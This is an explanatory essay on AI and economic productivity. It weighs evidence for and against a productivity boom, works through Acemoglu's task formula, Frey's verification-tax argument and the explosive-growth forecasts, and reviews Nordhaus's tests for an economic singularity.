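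Computing gives an idea of how long that route takes. Esposito and Zhang calculate that by 1998, firms that had hired their first employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of US payroll jobs. These firms had no old procedures to replace, but they took two decades to reach that share, and many would have formed without computers. AI may be speeding up the formation of new firms. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that 10 to 20 percent more new firms had formed in industries where AI suits the work. These firms are small, though, and job creation at new establishments does not yet show the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades therefore seems too long for software but plausible for hospitals and government offices, unless AI can do much of the reorganising itself.

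### Has the payoff begun?

Brynjolfsson estimates that US labour productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. That is nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent. Brynjolfsson thinks the economy is moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase", though he wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

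The estimate came after the government cut its figure for US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, each produced more on average. But the difference is only about a quarter of a percent of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls, so most of the acceleration does not depend on it.

Timing is a bigger problem. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, and that the technology's effect on national productivity still appears small. They still think large, lasting productivity gains from it are likely. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, doubted in February 2026 that AI was visible in the national data. He said a J-curve might explain its absence, but also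 that it might not.

The survey data on time savings give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. If workers turned every hour they saved into extra output, the 2.1 percent of hours saved in August 2026 would have raised labour productivity by about 2.1 percent since ChatGPT appeared, or a little over half a percentage point a year. That is less than half of the 1.3-point difference between 2025 and the previous decade, but it would still exceed steam's contribution at its peak (0.38 points) and come close to computing's in 1974–90 (0.68). Workers may overestimate the time they save, or use it for something other than work. The calculation also leaves out better-quality work and anything AI does without a worker involved.

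Comparisons between industries suggest a larger effect, perhaps an implausibly large one. *Mind the Gap* reports that US industries where worker adoption was 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends, but cautions that this link may not be causal. If the link were entirely causal and held for the whole economy, the 37 percent adoption of mid-2025 would have added almost 11 percent to US productivity in three years. But three years of growth at the 2025 rate would total only about 8 percent. Some of the link must therefore have another explanation. For example, industries where productivity growth was already speeding up may have adopted AI sooner.

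The clearest gains may be in the technology industries themselves, as some of computing's were. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output rose and employment fell in the information and communication industries in the third quarter of 2025, and he credited AI with a large contribution. Overhiring during the pandemic explains some of the earlier job cuts, but Brown noted that the cuts continued while business boomed. In other industries, the evidence comes mostly from what managers tell investors. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but AI's effects are not yet clear in national data.

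### "Not yet" or "not much"?

Weak early productivity figures could mean that firms are building intangible capital that will raise productivity later, or that AI doesn't help much. Employment data are ambiguous too. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an improvement in AI that takes seven years to spread lowers total paid hours by at most 0.23 percent before they recover. Payroll data are too noisy to show a dip that small, so steady employment is consistent with both their model and AI having no effect on jobs.

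Better measures of complementary investment would help distinguish the two accounts. For hidden investment to conceal one percentage point of productivity growth every year, firms would have to move roughly another 1 percent of the workforce, or some 1.6 million people in the US, into redesigning work each year. Researchers could survey firms about how much staff time they spend on this. If they spend very little, the J-curve effect can't be concealing much productivity growth.

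Firm-level data would be even more useful, because they could show what happens after a reorganisation is finished. An AI study like Damron's study of factory electrification would need to record when each firm changed its procedures, since the date it bought a subscription is not very informative. If firms that finished reorganising years ago are no more productive than similar firms that never began, it will be hard to argue that the gains from AI are still to come.

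National figures can help if economists remove the effects of the business cycle. Output per hour often rises in a boom, even without better technology, because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a total factor productivity series that adjusts for this and, unlike output per hour, leaves out the direct effect of new data centres. A sustained rise in the adjusted series, strongest in the industries where workers spend the most hours using AI, would be much better evidence that AI is paying off than one good year for output per hour.

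## How large could the gain be, and could AI break with every precedent?

The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series grew by just 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. A single year's growth is a poor basis for predicting the next decade. Longer-run forecasts range from gains too small to notice to growth many times faster than today's.

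### Adding up the tasks

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result called Hulten's theorem. If firms find a cheaper way to do a task, the gain to the whole economy is the task's share of total costs times the percentage they save. Halving the cost of a task that makes up 1 percent of all costs is therefore worth 0.5 percent. Acemoglu applied this to everything AI might do within ten years:

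gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × average cost saving

0.66% = 20% × 23% × 14.4%

The 20 percent is based on the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The 23 percent comes from a study that estimated how much of the work that computer vision could do would be worth automating. For the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by about 40 percent, and in the other, an AI assistant made customer-support workers 14 percent more productive. The average is 27 percent, but labour is only a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too optimistic, because both experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his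 estimate of the overall gain to about 0.5 percent.

Both experiments predate 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. The vision study is also an imperfect guide to chatbots, because a firm that commissions its own system for inspecting parts must recover the whole development cost, while the developer of a general chatbot spreads that cost over millions of users. The table shows how the result changes when the inputs rise. The 47 percent is the share of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' annotators thought AI could speed up with added software; the other new values are only illustrations.

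| Inputs | Tasks exposed (%) | Profitable share (%) | Cost saving (%) | Gain over ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20 | 23 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| Added software counted | 47 | 23 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Half of exposed tasks profitable | 20 | 50 | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| Cost saving doubled | 20 | 23 | 28.8 | 1.3 |
| All three changes | 47 | 50 | 28.8 | 6.8 |

No single change makes the gain large, but the three together raise it tenfold because the inputs are multiplied. A gain of 6.8 percent over ten years is about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly what computing contributed from 1974 to 1990.

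Acemoglu's original inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2 percent of labour costs after ten years (4.6 percent of tasks times 27 percent). American workers' estimates already provide a rough check. In August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, they put the time saved at 2.1 percent of all work hours. Either Acemoglu's inputs are too low, or workers overestimate their savings, or much of the saved time isn't turning into output. The flat San Francisco Fed series gives some support to the last two explanations.

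The formula also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. It omits new products and faster research, which matter most if AI is a method of invention. Acemoglu accepts that a far more capable AI would change the answer. He told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can), and doubted that it was near.

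### Could AI outdo the computer boom?

Banks have reached much higher figures by assuming that AI will follow the pattern of the electric motor and the PC. Goldman Sachs forecasts that generative AI could raise US productivity by 15 percent over the ten years after firms have widely adopted it, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

Robert Gordon expects AI to do less for productivity than electricity or computers did. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps had arrived during two decades of modest productivity growth, and that they were minor compared with the shift from horses to trucks or from trains to planes. He also doubts that AI can automate a large enough share of tasks to matter much. Smartphones do show that a technology can reach nearly everyone without raising output per hour much. But people bought phones largely for their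 own use, while many firms buy AI to get work done.

Gordon has a $400 bet with Erik Brynjolfsson on US productivity growth. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029 (McAfee 2026, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). Gordon said that growth had averaged 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so the rate would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win. However, Syverson (2026) puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent, in which case the rate would have to rise by about 20 percent.

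Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people together gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. But the bet is a poor test of Gordon's view of AI. Output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year during the computer boom, so Brynjolfsson would win with an average of 2 percent in the 2020s, even though that is well below the growth computing brought. Productivity growth could also exceed 1.8 percent for reasons unrelated to AI.

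The economist Carl Benedikt Frey gives a more specific reason to expect a smaller gain from AI than from computing. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could usually rely on the results if the inputs were right. AI produces work that looks finished but may contain convincing mistakes, so someone with enough expertise to have done the work has to check it. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this extra work the "verification tax".

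Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a memo. AI drafts it in ten minutes, but the lawyer then spends three hours checking the sources and reasoning. The lawyer saves 50 minutes, about a fifth of the original time, even though AI cut the drafting time by 96 percent. If checking takes four hours, the lawyer saves no time. Frey gives the real example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm that filed an emergency motion with fabricated citations in 2026. The opposing lawyers found the errors.

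Frey also compares two studies. In one, AI helped customer-support workers, whose tasks were standard and easy to evaluate. In the other, a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI, largely because of time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That trial is too old to be good evidence about the AI agents of late 2026. But even with much better models, checking the AI's work could still slow people down if mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

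Better AI could reduce the work of checking. If errors become rare enough, people can inspect a sample, as factories do with parts, and software can test some kinds of work automatically. Frey also proposes audit trails and clear standards for who is responsible, which institutions will take time to develop. If developing them is the main obstacle, verification will delay the rise in productivity further but need not limit the eventual gain. The gain will be smaller if checking permanently requires scarce experts, and Frey worries that firms are making experts scarcer by hiring and training fewer junior staff.

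### If AI replaces labour

Gordon and Frey treat AI as a tool that people use, while those who reject every precedent think it will eventually do those people's work as well.

Their argument starts from the fact that the older technologies all needed people to install and run them. Electrifying a factory, for example, took engineers and builders. The supply of workers also limited growth, because a factory that doubled its machines but kept the same staff would not usually double its output.

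AI could loosen both limits if it can replace labour across the economy, including in research and in the work of adopting AI. AI systems that do research could speed up their own improvement. If they can also redesign a firm's procedures and rebuild its old software, firms could adopt AI without waiting for scarce engineers and managers. On this view, past technologies spread slowly because people reorganise slowly, and their gains were modest because there were too few people to do the work.

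Software provides the best example so far. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Firms often keep outdated software for years because replacing it would occupy a whole team, so AI that can do this work removes a cause of delay. But a port is unusually easy to check because the old program shows how the new one should behave, so Frey's argument would lead us to expect large gains here. A hospital changing how it admits patients has no such reference to test against.

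In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain why replacing labour could raise the growth rate about tenfold. Before modern times, more output fed more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. Firms can use output to build AI workers, so the loop could return, and the AI workforce could grow much faster than any human population. Rapidly automating many tasks at once would add a further jump in output.

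Even in a fully automated economy, however, explosive growth would require machines that are cheap compared with what they produce. If labour no longer matters and technology stays fixed, output grows as fast as the stock of machines:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Capital and output then grow by 6.6 − 5, or about 1.6 percent a year, which is an ordinary rate. To grow by 30 percent a year with the same investment and depreciation, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year, recovering its own value in about seven months. Technical progress could raise output per dollar of capital that far, especially if AI does the research, but that progress is an additional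 requirement.

Some tasks will also remain slow for a long time. Humanoid robots are expensive, lack dexterity and have short battery lives, and most experts do not expect them to be widely used before the mid-2030s, according to the consultancy Continuum Economics. Regulators take time to approve new products, and designing a drug faster with AI does not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Customers may also want a person to be responsible for a diagnosis or a loan. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves give regulation up to a one-in-three chance of preventing explosive growth, according to Discover Magazine's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy*.

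Slow tasks limit the total gain from AI, but growth could still be far above anything that steam or electricity produced if AI took over the other tasks quickly enough. If every unit of output takes 100 hours of work and AI learns to do 80 of those hours for almost nothing, each unit then takes 20 hours. Output per hour rises fivefold and then stops rising until somebody speeds up the remaining work. Productivity grows by about 2.7 percent a year if the change takes sixty years, and by about 8.4 percent a year if it takes twenty.

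AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between what AI can do and what the economy uses it for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median date for full automation had been 2164. Forecasts that move by 48 years in one year deserve little weight, and these predate today's AI agents. The 69-year gap may also partly reflect how the survey worded the two questions.

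Growth forecasts vary just as much. In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI will drive explosive growth this century. He also estimated at least a 25 percent chance that growth will slow so much by 2100 that the world economy takes about fifty years to double. Anthropic's 2026 scenarios range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent annual economic growth, according to Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026).

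The economist Diane Coyle doubts that AI alone will drive growth, because a technology that becomes very cheap usually shrinks as a share of the economy. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of UK national income and printing 0.5 percent, though the economy depends on both. If AI makes thinking tasks cheap, people will spend more of their income on whatever remains scarce, which Coyle expects to include trust and human relationships. Her argument is a good reason not to extrapolate from the growth of AI companies' revenue. It is weaker against the full labour-replacement argument, in which AI and robots would produce most of the scarce things too.

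### Farming and industry as precedents

People who expect AI to replace labour often cite much larger changes than electrification as precedents. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a series of growth modes (hunting, then farming, then industry), each with a fairly steady growth rate. He estimated that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. After another change of that size, the world economy would double in weeks or even days.

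The same history can also be read as continuous acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains why the choice between these readings matters for forecasts. If growth accelerates continuously, it should already be increasing. Hanson's account allows growth to stay near its present rate until a new mode takes over, so ordinary growth today would be weak evidence against an explosion later.

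The data are too poor to settle this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one widely used set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth clearly rose around the industrial revolution, but that the rise could have been a one-off change rather than part of a long trend. A critic replied in the comments that continuous acceleration fits the better data since 1500 and needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate growth modes. Under either view, two past transitions are very little evidence about the timing or size of a third.

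*Explosive growth from substitution* proposes a mechanism, which would be more useful than a trend. It draws on a 2025 study of British growth by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Before industrialisation, land limited output because it supplied food, wood for fuel and fodder for working animals. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750, which should have made land scarcer and pushed up rents. Rents stayed almost flat, so production must have become less dependent on land. The essay attributes this change to steam power and coal. If AI frees production from dependence on labour in the same way, growth might accelerate sharply again.

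Steam fits this story badly because engines made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock in 1830. Coal fits better because it could replace firewood in homes and charcoal in ironworks without an engine. The comparison with AI is also limited, as the essay acknowledges, because labour has far more varied uses than farmland had, and AI might leave many of them unaffected.

The economist Matt Clancy replied to such comparisons in July 2026 that an acceleration equivalent to the industrial revolution's would today mean growth of about 2.8 percent a year. That is closer to the lowest of Anthropic's scenarios than to explosive growth. Conclusions differ this much partly because a past acceleration can be either added to today's growth rate or used to multiply it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that industrialisation raised growth from 0.2 to 1.2 percent a year, an increase of one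 percentage point, or sixfold. Starting from 2 percent today, adding one point gives 3 percent, while multiplying by six gives 12 percent.

We cannot choose a method from history alone. Adding a point seems reasonable if AI makes research and production somewhat better, as earlier inventions did. Multiplying makes sense only if there is a reason to expect growth to cause more growth, such as the loop in which output pays for more AI workers.

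### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether such a loop is starting. He defined an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly, and concluded that it was "not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows three of his tests and adds other indicators. The table shows its US readings as of July 2026.

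| What Nordhaus's test measures | Result expected near a singularity | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Firms spend a larger share of costs on machines as machines get cheaper | Not tracked; hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth | It rises | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | Still rising |
| Capital relative to output | It rises, perhaps faster and faster | Not tracked; could eventually fall instead |
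| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises | Rising on most measures |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts | It rises | Not tracked; few regular estimates |

The lab classes two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and it sees "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both continued upward trends that began before generative AI. The lab compares recent values with 2010 levels, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence.

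Labour's share of output in US nonfarm business fell to 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Nordhaus's test requires a falling labour share, but this level is still very far from an economy that runs without labour. The share can also fall for reasons other than automation, such as weaker competition between firms.

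A narrower indicator comes closer to testing the loop itself. The lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. That share would be 100 percent if machines could build more machines with no paid labour, but it has been flat or has fallen slightly.
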